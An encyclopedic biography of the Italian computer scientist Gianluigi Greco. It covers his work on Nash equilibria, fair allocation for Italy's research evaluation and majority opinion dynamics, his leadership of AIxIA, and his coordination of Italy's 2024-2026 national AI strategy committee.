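# Gianluigi Greco: computer scientist, university rector and coordinator of Italy's national AI strategy

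## Education and early research in Calabria, Vienna and Oxford, to 2009

Gianluigi Greco is an Italian computer scientist and a full professor at the University of Calabria (Unical), at Rende, near Cosenza in southern Italy. He is also the university's rector, for a term that runs from 2025 to 2031, according to *Greco Gianluigi*, a biography from the Italian rectors' conference (CRUI). In January 2022 he became president of the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence (AIxIA), a scientific society with more than 1,500 members, according to his SFSCON speaker biography, *Gianluigi Greco*. The government has twice since 2023 set up an expert committee to write the national AI strategy, and he has coordinated both. In his research he has mostly looked for the conditions under which hard computational problems become easy.

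### Degree, doctorate and the years abroad

Greco studied at Unical. Only me.sh's *Gianluigi Greco*, an unsourced profile, names the subject of his first degree, computer engineering. Prima Pagina News' *Unical, alla guida del Dipartimento di Matematica e Informatica rimane Gianluigi Greco* (2024) dates his graduation to 20 October 2010, which cannot be right because he took his doctorate five years earlier. The intended year may have been 2000, which would fit his first publications in 2001, but this is a guess.

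An older University of Calabria staff profile, *Gianluigi GRECO*, lists a PhD in computer science from the university in 2005, and the dblp bibliography page *Gianluigi Greco* gives the thesis title as *Game theory and artificial intelligence*. Neither names a supervisor. Greco is not on the university's alumni list for its doctorate in mathematics and informatics, which pairs students with supervisors but starts with the class of 2001. dblp lists eight journal articles and forty-three conference papers under his name up to the end of 2005. In July of that year he co-founded Artémat, a company that built business games for recruitment and management training, in which players compete in a simulated market.

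During his doctorate he visited the Vienna University of Technology. His personal page at the University of Calabria, *Gianluigi Greco*, dates the visit to 2003, while the older staff profile dates it to 2004. In 2006 he was a visiting researcher at the Oxford University Computing Laboratory. Georg Gottlob, a logician and database theorist who became one of his main co-authors, worked in Vienna and later held a chair at Oxford, according to Prima Pagina News. Gottlob was probably his host on both visits, though this is an inference from their joint papers and shared addresses.

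In a CalabriaNews24 interview of 23 November 2026, *Gianluigi Greco, il rettore dell'Unical si racconta*, Greco recalled the possibility of continuing his work at Oxford when he was a young researcher. He found it very attractive and thought about it for a long time, but he went back to Calabria, although that seemed the harder choice at the time. He did not mention a formal offer, and he was looking back over twenty years as rector of the university he had returned to.

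His next post was in Italy, as a research associate at ICAR, the National Research Council's institute for high-performance computing and networking, in 2007 and 2008. His personal page and Prima Pagina News both list those years. The older staff profile lists 2011 and 2012, which may be an error or refer to a second appointment.

### Databases, logic and event logs

Greco wrote his earliest papers with Sergio Greco and Ester Zumpano. Some are about ranking web pages, but the longer-lasting subject was databases that contain contradictory data. If two merged customer lists give different birth dates for the same person, a query about that person's age has no safe answer. The three studied how to repair such a database and what one can still reliably learn from it. They used logic programming, in which the programmer writes rules and the computer derives what follows from them.

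Greco worked with Nicola Leone and Wolfgang Faber on "magic sets", a technique for rewriting a query so that the computer ignores facts irrelevant to the answer. Leone later described Greco as a member of his AI research group. Greco also worked with Leone and Francesco Scarcello on finding the most efficient order for the steps of a database query. Leone, Gottlob, Greco and a larger European group built INFOMIX, a system for querying incomplete and inconsistent data sources together. The European Commission rated the project a "success story", according to the older University of Calabria profile.

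Greco also worked on process mining, with Domenico Saccà, Antonella Guzzo and Luigi Pontieri. Process mining reconstructs how an organisation, such as a hospital or an insurer, actually works from the log of events it records for each case. A single flow chart covering every case tends to be too imprecise to be useful, so in papers of 2004 and 2006 the four sorted the logs into clusters of similar cases so that each cluster could have its own, more precise model.

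Greco wrote with Gottlob about games, auctions and constraint satisfaction, the general problem of choosing values for many variables so that all the conditions in a list hold. Hypertree decomposition, a way of arranging a complex problem as a tree of small parts, connects this work to the database papers. Gottlob, Leone and Scarcello had developed it for database queries. Greco won his first major prize for applying it to game theory.

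### The pure Nash equilibria paper

Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello presented a first version of *Pure Nash Equilibria: Hard and Easy Games* at a conference in 2003, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the complete version in 2005 (the open-access copy is dated 2011). The paper considers games in which all players simultaneously pick one action, once. In a pure Nash equilibrium, each player chooses a definite action and no player would gain by changing only their own. John Nash proved in 1951 that an equilibrium always exists if players may randomise, but without randomising there may be none. For example, if one player wants to match the other's action and the other wants to differ, one of them will always prefer to switch.

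Gottlob and colleagues proved that deciding whether a given game has such an equilibrium is NP-complete, which puts it among the problems whose solutions are easy to check but for which nobody knows a fast general method. Checking a proposed equilibrium only requires seeing whether any player has a better action. Finding one is harder, because each additional player with two actions doubles the number of joint choices. The problem stays NP-complete even if every player has only three possible actions and at most three "neighbours", the other players whose actions affect their payoff.

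The proof turns a logic puzzle into a game. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or not-B or C", and the task is to make every clause true by setting each letter to true or false, a standard NP-complete problem. Each letter and each clause becomes a player that can play *true*, *false* or a third action, *u*. If the letter players' choices satisfy all the clauses and the clause players all play *true*, everyone earns the top payoff of 3 and no one gains by switching. If a clause fails, its player does better by switching to *u*. The letter players in that clause then do better with *u* as well, at which point the clause player does better with *false*, and the letter players do better returning to *true* or *false*, so play never settles. The game's equilibria therefore match the puzzle's solutions one for one, and a fast method for finding an equilibrium would also solve the puzzle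 quickly.

That game is full of loops, but a simpler structure does not by itself make the problem easier. In a second construction, the letter players earn the same whatever they do, one extra player checks whether their choices solve the puzzle, and another watches only the checker. When the puzzle is unsolved, these two keep changing their moves in response to each other and never settle. A diagram of who depends on whom has no loops, yet the problem is still NP-complete. The difficulty here comes from the checker's payoff, which a short program can compute but which, with twenty letters, would fill a table of more than four million rows.

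Tangled dependencies and payoffs packed into compact programs are therefore separate sources of hardness, and the paper's main positive result deals with both. A pure Nash equilibrium is easy to find, or to rule out, when the dependencies are close enough to a tree and the payoffs are given as tables over each player and their neighbours. If each player has few enough neighbours, the payoffs need not be given as tables, because a computer can write the tables out itself in reasonable time. The permitted number of neighbours may grow with the logarithm of the size of the game's description, divided by the logarithm of the number of actions.

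#### Twenty shops in a row

Suppose twenty shopkeepers on a street each decide whether to open late or close. Their choices can combine in 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways. But each shopkeeper's payoff depends only on their own choice and those of the shops next door. Opening late earns 1 if no neighbour opens late and loses 1 if any does, while closing earns 0. A table of eight rows therefore covers every case for a shopkeeper in the middle of the street, and four rows are enough for each of the two at the ends. Twenty tables with a total of 152 rows describe the whole game.

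The first step is to strike out each row in which the shopkeeper concerned would gain by switching. For a shopkeeper with two neighbours, four of the eight rows survive:

| Left neighbour | Shopkeeper | Right neighbour | Better off switching? | Row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed | closed | closed | yes, from 0 to 1 | struck out |
| closed | open | closed | no | kept |
| closed | closed | open | no | kept |
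| closed | open | open | yes, from −1 to 0 | struck out |
| open | closed | closed | no | kept |
| open | open | closed | yes, from −1 to 0 | struck out |
| open | closed | open | no | kept |
| open | open | open | yes, from −1 to 0 | struck out |

For the shop at each end of the street, two rows remain in the table, one where it is open and its neighbour is closed, and one where it is closed and its neighbour is open. An equilibrium is now any choice of one remaining row from each table such that the chosen rows are consistent about which shops are open. Finding such a choice is an ordinary constraint satisfaction problem, and Gottlob and colleagues showed that its solutions are exactly the equilibria of the game.

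The second step joins the tables, using a method that Mihalis Yannakakis published for database queries in 1981. The method starts at the far end, with tables 19 and 20. Both involve shops 19 and 20, so it deletes every row of table 19 that agrees with no row of table 20. This removes one row, in which both shops close. It then uses the remaining rows of table 19 to filter table 18, and so on back to table 1. If table 1 ends up empty, the game has no equilibrium. Here both of its rows remain, so an equilibrium exists.

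A pass back down the street finds an equilibrium. It starts with any row in table 1, such as shop 1 open and shop 2 closed, then takes a row in table 2 that agrees with it, and so on. The filtering has already removed the dead ends, so the pass never has to backtrack. One result is the alternating pattern of open and closed shops, which is one of 265 equilibria among just over a million joint choices. Each direction takes nineteen comparisons between tables of at most four rows.

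A negative answer comes just as fast. If shopkeeper 20 wants only to match shopkeeper 19, and 19 wants only to differ from 20, no surviving row of table 19 agrees with any row of table 20. Table 19 therefore empties at the first comparison, every table after it empties in turn, and the answer is no.

#### From lines to tangles

Comparing adjacent tables is enough because the tables that involve any one shopkeeper are consecutive, so if two distant tables conflict, some adjacent pair between them conflicts too. The same holds for any game whose tables can be arranged in a tree so that the tables involving each player are connected. No such tree exists if the street is a ring, with shops 1 and 20 as neighbours.

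A hypertree decomposition avoids this problem by letting each node of the tree hold several tables. For the ring, two are enough. Each node combines shop 1's table with that of one other shop, from shop 3 to shop 19. This gives seventeen combined tables, each with at most sixteen rows. They form a line, so the same two passes work again, with the tables of shops 2 and 20 serving as extra filters at the two ends. Formally, for each player, some node must cover that player and all their neighbours, and the nodes in which any one player appears must be connected. Two further conditions govern which tables a node uses. The width of a decomposition is the largest number of tables at any node, and the hypertree width of a game is the smallest width of any of its hypertree decompositions. The row of shops has hypertree width 1 and the ring has hypertree width 2.

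Width matters because combining *k* tables of *r* rows each can produce *r* to the power of *k* rows. This becomes impractical unless *k* is a small fixed number that doesn't grow with the game. For any fixed *k*, a computer can test in polynomial time whether a decomposition of that width exists, and build one if it does. When payoffs are given as tables and the width is bounded, the problem can also be solved efficiently by many processors working in parallel.

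A strong Nash equilibrium is one in which no group of players can change their actions together so that all of them gain. Deciding whether one exists remains NP-complete even when the game is given as tables and its structure has no loops, and in general it is harder still. Gottlob and colleagues believed that the combined restrictions apply to many natural games, such as those in which companies each watch a limited number of competitors, but they offered no data. The theorems' usefulness in economics depends on how many real games are close to trees.

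### The prizes of 2008 and 2009

Between 2001 and 2006, conference organisers selected six of Greco's papers and invited longer versions for journals. In 2008 the equilibrium paper won the IJCAI-JAIR Best Paper Prize. His department's page at the University of Calabria, *Gianluigi Greco*, describes this as an annual prize for an outstanding article from the previous five calendar years of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. The prize is for a single paper, so Gottlob and Scarcello share the credit equally with Greco.

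In 2009 Greco received the Marco Somalvico Award, an individual award that AIxIA, the society he would later lead, gives each year to the young Italian researcher who has contributed most to artificial intelligence. By the end of that year, dblp listed twenty journal articles and seventy-two conference papers by him, most of them on databases, logic programming and process mining rather than games.

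## Later research, honours and running a department, 2010 to 2025

Greco worked much more on games and groups after 2010. dblp lists 34 further journal articles and 52 conference papers under his name from 2010 to 2025. He kept publishing on databases and hypertree decompositions, but he also wrote about how people form coalitions, divide what they earn together and influence one another's opinions. Each player acted alone in his prize-winning equilibrium paper, whereas he later more often studied whether a group can reach a good result and whether its members have reason to accept their shares.

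### Dividing the credit for joint papers

In 2012 Italy's research evaluation agency, ANVUR, launched the VQR, an assessment of the country's research from 2004 to 2010. Authors first scored their own papers against published criteria. Each university then chose up to three papers per researcher, assigning each paper to at most one author, to maximise the total of these scores. ANVUR then scored the chosen papers itself, and the ministry was to divide research funds among universities in proportion to the results.

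It makes no difference to a university which co-author a joint paper counts for, but it may matter a great deal to the co-authors, especially if they work in different departments and the university uses the same scores to divide its money internally. ANVUR had set no rule for that division. In *Mechanisms for Fair Allocation Problems*, Greco and Scarcello (2012) looked for a rule that would be fair and give nobody a reason to lie. They belonged to different departments of Unical themselves, and they remark in a footnote that this was no coincidence. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published their final version in 2014.

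Their running example has two researchers, here called Anna and Bruno. Anna has papers of her own worth 10, 7 and 7, Bruno has papers of his own worth 10, 8 and 7, and together they wrote two more worth 8 each. With three papers per person, the best possible total is 51. The university can reach it by assigning one joint paper to each of them, or by assigning both to Anna and letting Bruno submit all three of his own. The choice changes what they get under the two most obvious rules:

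| Rule | One joint paper each | Both joint papers to Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit to the assigned author | Anna 25, Bruno 26 | Anna 26, Bruno 25 |
| Co-authors halve each submitted joint paper | Anna 25, Bruno 26 | Anna 18, Bruno 33 |
| Shapley value | Anna 25.5, Bruno 25.5 | Anna 25.5, Bruno 25.5 |

Both obvious rules also reward lying. If the assigned author gets full credit, Anna can declare that her two 7-point papers are worth only 2 each. The university then assigns her both joint papers, and she gets 26 instead of 25. Nobody can catch her, because the papers she undervalued never reach ANVUR. If co-authors halve the credit, she gains by declaring that the same two papers are worth 9 each. The university then submits all three of her own papers, plus one joint paper through Bruno, and she gets 24 + 4 = 28. The university's true total falls to 50. Greco and Scarcello also considered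 sharing the money in proportion to the value of everything each person had written, but that would rely on unchecked scores.

Their own rule uses the Shapley value. If the researchers joined the university one at a time, each arrival would raise the best possible total by some amount. A researcher's share is the average of that amount over all possible orders of arrival. If Anna comes first, she adds 26, from her best paper and the two joint ones. If she comes after Bruno, who could also score 26 alone, she adds 51 − 26 = 25. Her average is 25.5, and so is his. If Bruno's best paper were worth 13 instead of 10, all three extra points would go to him.

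#### Why honesty pays

The Shapley value depends on what every possible subgroup could have scored alone. Greco and Scarcello proved that it can be calculated without scores for papers that ANVUR never saw, because once the university has chosen a best set of papers for everyone, that set always contains a best set for any subgroup. They proved this by contradiction. If a paper left out of the university's choice could improve a subgroup's total, the university could have exchanged papers and improved its own total. In the example, both of the university's options include the two joint papers that Anna would want if she were alone.

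After ANVUR has scored the submitted papers, the university computes Anna's share from the verified scores, whatever she declared. Her share is an average of the differences between a group's score with her and its score without her. She can't influence the second score, and the first is highest when the university has chosen papers by their true values. She still gets 25.5 if she undervalues her two 7-point papers, but she gets 24.5 if she exaggerates them, because the university has submitted a weaker set.

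Greco and Scarcello ruled out punishing researchers for false declarations because a gap between an author's score and ANVUR's may simply reflect the reviewer's judgement. Punishment would also have been politically difficult, since some researchers had already announced that they would boycott the exercise.

They proved that telling the truth is each researcher's best choice whatever the others declare. When everyone does so, the university gets its highest possible total, the shares add up to that total, and they are the same whichever of the best selections is used. Economists had shown in the 1970s that, in general, no mechanism can guarantee truthfulness, the best outcome and a balanced budget at once. Checking the scores before paying makes the combination possible here. A department gets at least what the university would lose without it and at most what its members could score alone,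 so a department with no outside co-authors keeps exactly its own score.

The drawback is that the shares are hard to compute, because the number of possible groups grows so quickly. Two researchers form three groups, but thirty form more than a billion. Greco and Scarcello proved that computing the shares is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems of counting solutions and makes a fast exact method very unlikely. They offered two alternatives that sample groups at random. The first keeps honesty the best choice in every case but may distribute slightly more or less than the total. The second distributes exactly the total, but honesty is the best choice only on average. With Francesco Lupia, they later returned to Greco's older theme and looked for tree-like patterns of co-authorship that make the exact calculation easy.

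The guarantees depend on the strong assumption that authors can predict ANVUR's scores. If honest authors misjudge their papers, the university may still submit the wrong ones. The 2012 paper presents a design with proofs but no trial on a real university's data. Greco also took the subject to a wider audience, with a tutorial on the VQR at a summer school on fair division in Grenoble and a popular essay listed on his University of Calabria page.

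### How half a network can convert the rest

Greco's second major prize for a single paper was for *Reasoning about Consensus when Opinions Diffuse through Majority Dynamics* (2018), written with Vincenzo Auletta and Diodato Ferraioli of the University of Salerno. The paper begins with the example of a department choosing between a restaurant and a pizzeria for dinner. Each member starts with a preference and then gives way to social pressure. A member is ready to switch if more than half of their friends hold the other opinion, while a tie changes nothing. Members switch one at a time until nobody is ready to switch.

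The three asked how many people must hold an opinion at the start so that it can spread to everyone, if an outsider chooses those people. They assumed that people switch in the order most favourable to that opinion. Their main theorem is that half the network, rounded up, is enough in any connected network. They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a suitable half.

#### Six colleagues

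A network of six people shows why the choice matters. A, B and C are all friends with one another, and so are D, E and F. The only other friendship is between C and D.

Suppose A, B and C want pizza and the others want the restaurant. Nobody changes their mind, because even C and D each have two friends who agree with them and only one who doesn't. An opinion held by half the network may therefore fail to spread, depending on which half holds it.

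Now suppose A, D and E want pizza instead. F's only friends are D and E, so F switches to pizza. C has two friends who want pizza, A and D, and one who doesn't, so C switches too. B's friends, A and C, now both want pizza, so B switches and everyone agrees. But the order matters. Both of A's friends start out wanting the restaurant, so if A moves first, A switches to the restaurant and pizza can never spread beyond D, E and F.

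Two supporters can't convert this network. None of the fifteen possible pairs can end up with more than four supporters in total, even with the best order of moves. In other networks a much smaller minority is enough. If one person has five friends who know nobody else, that person can convert all five, as long as the friends move first.

The algorithm starts from any division of the network into two equal halves and exchanges people between them so that more friendships cross the dividing line. Only one of the seven friendships crosses it in the failed attempt above, compared with five in the successful one. People with most of their friends on the other side are the ones who will switch. Simple exchanges can get stuck when clusters of people have their friends evenly divided, and much of the proof concerns how to break up those clusters without undoing earlier progress.

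#### Minorities and lasting disagreement

However, Auletta and colleagues proved that, for any fixed fraction below one half, deciding whether a group of that size can convert a given network is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. They showed that a fast method for deciding this would also solve a standard hard problem, finding a small set of points that touches every link in a network. Even deciding whether a minority can grow to slightly more than double its size is NP-hard.

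They also settled a question that other researchers had left open, whether it is easy to tell if a network allows both opinions to survive. Both can survive in the network of two trios, as in the failed pizza campaign, but the general problem is NP-complete.

Auletta and colleagues connected the results to manipulation. Someone who can plant an opinion in half of a social network could use their algorithm to choose the people, while the hardness results show that the choice is computationally hard for someone who can reach fewer people. That offers limited protection, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases and a rough method may work well enough on an ordinary network. But the algorithm requires a complete map of who influences whom, and its guarantee depends on people switching opinions in a favourable order, which an outsider may not control.

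*On the complexity of opinion consensus under majority dynamics* (2019), a follow-up Greco wrote with his Salerno colleagues Auletta and Ferraioli, showed that with more than two opinions it is NP-hard even to decide whether a given starting position can lead to consensus. The longer journal version, *On the complexity of reasoning about opinion diffusion under majority dynamics* (2020), also written with them, identified tree-like networks on which the hard questions become tractable.

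### Social impact, medicine and ChatGPT

Greco returned to fairness, now considering that the way people divide things may matter to everyone else. *Fair Division with Social Impact* (Flammini, Greco and Varricchio, 2024), which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025, gives the example of a government assigning green projects to companies. Each company values a project by its profit, while society values it by the emissions that particular company would cut.

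They required a division in which no company would prefer another's projects to its own after disregarding some single project in the other's bundle. This standard, "envy-freeness up to one good", can always be met, but it can reduce the social benefit. Suppose four companies value twelve projects equally, and only one company would cut any emissions, by one unit per project. Giving that company all twelve projects would cut emissions by twelve units, but the standard requires giving each company three, which would cut them by only three units. With *n* companies, the standard can reduce the social benefit to one *n*th of its maximum, and several other standards of fairness do no better.

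For companies that all rank the projects in the same order, Flammini and colleagues found a fast method that never does worse than that. For arbitrary preferences their guarantee is weaker, and the loss can grow with the square of the number of companies. The conflict disappears under the paper's definition of "socially aware" envy, in which companies take social impact into account when they judge what is fair. Some division with the greatest possible social benefit is then always fair up to one good. Deligkas and Eiben (2025), in *Dividing Indivisible Items for the Benefit of All*, built on this model and found a similar divide in how hard the problem is to compute. Finding a fair division with the greatest social impact is NP-hard for unaware participants under various fairness standards, but takes polynomial time for aware ones. The problem becomes hard again as soon as the definition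 of awareness is loosened.

Much of Greco's other recent work applies machine learning to medicine, often with Carlo Adornetto, Pierangela Bruno and Francesco Calimeri. They have worked on genetic data, X-ray microscope scans and the prediction of heart disease in patients with fatty liver disease. In 2025 he and four co-authors published an article in *Soft Computing* that evaluated ChatGPT on the shortest-path problem. The task is to find the shortest route between two points in a network, which conventional algorithms do quickly and exactly.

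None of the titles dblp lists for him concerns the alignment or safety of advanced AI, which means making very capable systems pursue the goals their developers intend and keeping them under control. The closest are the papers on honest reporting and on manipulating opinion, whose agents are people or abstract decision-makers.

### Honours and editorial work

The Kurt Gödel Society gave Greco a research prize in 2014 for work on the logical foundations of artificial intelligence. That year he was also an invited professor at Paris Dauphine University. In 2018 the majority-dynamics paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main conferences.

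Greco later received two fellowships for his overall standing as a researcher. The European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI) elected him a fellow in 2020, its most prestigious honour according to his AIxIA biography. The Asia-Pacific Artificial Intelligence Association (AAIA) made him a fellow in 2022, according to his SFSCON biography.

He became an associate editor of *Artificial Intelligence*, one of the field's leading journals, and joined the editorial board of *Intelligenza Artificiale*, the official journal of AIxIA. With Mario Alviano and Scarcello, he edited the proceedings of AIxIA's annual conference, held at Rende in November 2019. Greco became the association's president just over two years later. He sat on the 2021 national committee that decided which computer scientists qualified for professorships in Italy.

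### The department and the companies

Greco has headed Unical's Department of Mathematics and Computer Science since 2018, according to his biography on the Government of Canada's *Canada-Italy Joint Advisory Group on Artificial Intelligence* page. He was a full professor when that biography was written, but neither it nor his Italian profiles give the year he was promoted. Prima Pagina News reported in 2024 that he would remain head of the department. He also coordinated the doctoral programme in mathematics and informatics and sat on the university's academic senate.

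Georg Gottlob, Greco's co-author on the equilibrium paper, has since also joined the University of Calabria. DLVSystem, an AI company co-founded by Gottlob that works with the university, announced the appointment in an undated notice describing him as an emeritus professor at Oxford and a fellow of the Royal Society. The notice does not mention Greco, so any part he played in bringing Gottlob to Calabria can only be inferred.

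Greco co-founded Artémat, the 2005 business-games company, and IDUM, a university spin-off that runs online tourism platforms. From 2010 to 2012 he led Unical's part in a project on business games for the tourism industry. From 2017 to 2021 he coordinated Explora Process, a project under a regional development programme through which the Calabrian government also funded part of his work on majority opinion.

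## The AIxIA presidency and the first government committee, 2022 to 2024

Well before he led AIxIA, Greco won its young researcher's award and was an editor of its 2019 conference proceedings. The Rende campus hosted that conference and the European conference on logic and AI in the same year, Prima Pagina News reported. AIxIA describes itself as a non-profit society that promotes AI research and teaching and tries to raise public awareness of the field (AIxIA, 2022).

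Greco was probably elected president by the procedure that AIxIA (2026) described for his successor, in which the members elect a board and the board elects the president at its first meeting. The outgoing president, Piero Poccianti, told members before the 2021 assembly that they would vote online after it. They voted on 15 December 2021, according to AIxIA's *Board Elections and New Appointments* (2022). This notice, dated 19 January, lists Greco as president and Davide Bacciu and Chiara Ghidini as vice-presidents. It gives no vote count and mentions no other candidate.

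Under Greco, AIxIA held its annual conference in Udine in 2022 and in Rome in 2023. The Rome meeting, from 6 to 9 November, marked the centenary of Italy's National Research Council (CNR), and the organisers expected more than 350 researchers, according to AIxIA's *22nd International Conference Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). AIxIA and a national laboratory of university computer scientists also surveyed AI teaching in Italy and found more than 160 programmes with AI-related courses at 53 universities. Greco also gave interviews as president, including one with the news agency Adnkronos in March 2022 about AI weapons and the war in Ukraine, which is listed on AIxIA's press page, *Sala stampa*.

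### How the government formed its committee

Italy already had an AI plan, a strategic programme for 2022-2024 that three ministries issued a year before ChatGPT appeared. It followed work by thirty experts on proposals in 2020 and by nine on the next version in autumn 2021, according to AIRIC (2022), an AI research centre at the Polytechnic University of Milan. Greco was not one of the nine.

On 6 July 2023 the interministerial committee for digital policy decided to revise that programme, and a decree of 13 October created a committee of experts to support Alessio Butti, the undersecretary in charge of AI policy since November 2022 (Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri, 2026). On 9 November, the last day of AIxIA's conference in Rome, Butti attended the presentation of the expert committee at the city's foreign press association, with Greco as coordinator.

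The announcement, *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2023) by the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID), identifies Greco as a professor at Unical and president of AIxIA, and describes the members collectively as people of proven competence and experience. It does not explain why he was made coordinator. Neither does AgID's *Determinazione direttoriale*, the order of 7 November that organised the committee's support staff, or the later account from the prime minister's office. When Butti commented on the finished strategy in 2024, he thanked the experts as a group.

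The committee had thirteen members in November 2023, and almost all of them were academics. Besides Greco there were:

- from science and engineering, the astrophysicist Viviana Acquaviva of the City University of New York, Rita Cucchiara of Modena and Reggio Emilia, Silvestro Micera of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, and Virginio Cantoni, an emeritus professor at Pavia;
- from the leadership of research institutions, Maria Chiara Carrozza, president of the CNR, and Guido Boella, deputy rector at Turin;
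- from management, Agostino La Bella and Giuliano Noci;
- from law and security, the constitutional lawyer Edoardo Carlo Raffiotta and Ranieri Razzante, who taught about money laundering and cybersecurity rules;
- from ethics and communication, Paolo Benanti, a theologian who advised Pope Francis on AI, and the science communicator Marco Camisani Calzolari.

Antonio Teti had joined the committee by July 2024, bringing it to fourteen members. AgID did not describe any of the original thirteen as working for a technology company or specialising in the safety of advanced AI.

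A secretariat of nineteen people supported them without pay or expenses. Its members could propose ideas at meetings, and they took the minutes and prepared the committee's documents, including a final summary due by 31 January 2024. The strategy does not attribute passages to individuals, so Greco's share of the writing is unknown.

The work took longer than planned. In March 2024 Butti's department was still preparing the strategy, according to what appears to be a speech of his on the website of the trade publication CorCom (2024). An AgID programme, apparently for the same event, lists Greco as a speaker for both AIxIA and the committee.

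#### The separate commission on journalism

Another government body, known as the Algorithms Commission, studied how AI would affect publishing and journalism. It belonged to a different department and answered to another undersecretary, Alberto Barachini. Giuliano Amato, a former prime minister, was its first chair. Benanti replaced him in January 2024, according to ANSA's *Father Benanti new president of AI commission* (2024).

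Benanti was already on Greco's committee, and L'Indipendente's *La commissione algoritmi funzione guida e il suo oscuro perimetro di azione* (2024) found it unclear what his double role would mean for the two groups. Benanti later described the commission's main task as studying AI's impact on the publishing industry, whereas Greco's committee had to plan for the whole country. But their work was not completely separate, because Barachini intended to send the commission's first report to Butti as well as to Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni.

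### The open letter on generative models

On 26 November 2023, seventeen days after the committee's presentation, AIxIA publicly asked the government to support regulation of generative AI in an open letter, the *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*. AIxIA was the first of nine organisations listed under it. The European Union was then in the final negotiations over the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk. The signatories wanted the final text to include clear rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies use to build products such as chatbots.

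The signatories argued mainly that the law should regulate model developers because they can prevent harm that the companies using their models cannot. A small European company may build a product on a large foreign developer's model, but it cannot check the training data or correct faults inside the model. If the law regulates only the finished product, the small company carries all the responsibility for something it does not control. Rules for the developer would shift part of that responsibility to the company that can fix the faults. The signatories rejected voluntary codes of conduct as a substitute because nobody can punish a company for breaking one.

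They also listed the models' technical faults, including bias, invented answers and reasoning that is hard to interpret, and warned that the models made disinformation easy to produce. They used the term "existential risks" to mean risks to democracy, science and work rather than to human survival.

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers to have warned about the technology's dangers, signed as individuals. So did both AIxIA vice-presidents, the association's former president Poccianti, and Cucchiara from the government committee. Several of Greco's Unical colleagues also signed, including his co-editor Mario Alviano.

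Greco did not sign in his own name, but he was president of AIxIA, one of the nine organisations. His SFSCON biography also lists him as a board member of the Italian Society for the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, another of the nine, but does not give the date he joined. The missing signature is therefore weak evidence that he disagreed. He may not have signed because of his new position as an adviser to the government that the letter addressed, but this is a guess.

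### What the strategy proposed

The complete strategy came out on 22 July 2024, about six months after the secretariat's deadline. In AgID's *Strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale 2024-2026*, the committee described Italy as better at studying AI than at using it. Italy ranked seventh in the world for AI publications in 2022, with 3,261. But only 15% of its small and medium-sized companies had started an AI pilot project that year. Italy also had the EU's lowest share of graduates in computing and communications, at 1.5%.

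The committee concluded that Italy should develop some of its own technology, particularly for industries in which it was already strong, such as manufacturing, food and tourism. It proposed 27 actions. Three were meant to support all the others: a national register of datasets and models, better communication networks, and a foundation to run the strategy.

Every publicly funded project would have to enter its datasets and models in the register, under rules about who could see and reuse them. A company making tools for furniture factories, for example, might then start from an existing model instead of training one from scratch. The foundation would maintain the register, manage a fund and report on progress every year. The committee suggested placing the foundation directly under the prime minister's office.

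#### Research and education

The committee's most urgent research proposal was an exceptional plan to hire AI researchers in universities, research institutes and companies, with permanent posts for the best of them. Italy's post-pandemic recovery plan had paid for many researchers on fixed-term contracts, and the committee expected the country to lose them when the money ran out. For comparison, it cited Germany's €500 million for 150 new AI professorships.

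It also wanted to extend FAIR, a national research partnership funded by the same recovery plan. This would have helped institutions that committee members belonged to. CNR centres took part in FAIR, and Unical was one of the ten centres that organised its research. Greco's long-standing co-author Francesco Scarcello and the then rector, Nicola Leone, were the joint scientific leads at Unical.

Another action would fund language models based on Italian, including some that also handle images or sound. The committee accepted that private companies were spending more on the largest models than Italy could afford, so it suggested concentrating on uses such as health care and public administration. Projects would compete in stages, and only the successful ones would continue.

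The committee wanted to train schoolteachers in AI before their pupils and to include an introductory AI course in every university degree, even in the humanities. It recommended at least forty scholarships a year for each of the five branches of the national AI doctorate. It also proposed retraining workers, with special attention to those who might struggle with the change, for instance because of their age.

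#### Public administration and business

The committee proposed three sets of guidelines for public administration, on adopting, buying and building AI. They were meant to stop each town or agency from developing its own incompatible system. National pilot projects would then test services such as filling in forms automatically or checking administrative decisions against the law. Officials would train at a new AI department in the national school of administration.

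The committee's main idea for business was a network of "facilitators". Each would cover one or more industries, find out what the smaller companies in them needed, and bring in Italian software firms to build tools that many of those companies could share. The committee also wanted laboratories run jointly by companies and universities, and more money for start-ups. Italy had 0.68 AI start-ups per million inhabitants, against 2.05 in France and 1.99 in Germany.

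### Regulation and safety

The committee counted "national overregulation" among the risks facing its strategy. Companies already had to follow European laws on data, online services and digital markets, which several authorities enforced, and the AI Act would add more rules. The committee opposed further Italian rules. It preferred guidelines, help with certification costs, and "sandboxes", in which companies can test a product in a controlled setting.

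This does not contradict the open letter, which asked for European rather than Italian rules on model developers. But the letter's signatories presented regulation mainly as protection for small companies, while the committee paid more attention to its cost to them.

The chapter on regulation was already out of date when it appeared, because the EU had published the final AI Act a few days earlier. The chapter describes the law in the future tense and relies on what it calls the "current versions" of the text. The Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri later wrote of an update to the strategy after the AI Act's approval, but the chapter shows little sign of one.

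The committee complained that the international debate had sometimes obscured the benefits of AI. It decided to analyse only the risks of carrying out its own strategy, and left the wider ones to European regulation. The first risk on its list was "not doing", which included merely importing other countries' technology. The second was cultural homogenisation, the fear that foreign models would spread ideas and values that do not fit Italian society. The other four were overregulation, disruption at work, a wider digital divide, and failure of the strategy itself. The committee thought catastrophic long-term predictions about jobs were probably unreliable, and expected new occupations to replace existing ones.

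Some of the actions address safety. Developers of the Italian models would have to disclose their sources of training data, guard against invented answers and make AI-generated content traceable. An ethics committee would have to approve each project's general plan and methods. The government committee also suggested research on making systems more robust where failures could be dangerous. But none of the 27 actions concerns losing control of advanced AI, its misuse to build weapons of mass destruction, or tests for dangerous abilities in the most powerful models. The committee cited as background the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on the risks of AI, and of foundation models in particular, but it proposed nothing to put the declaration into practice.

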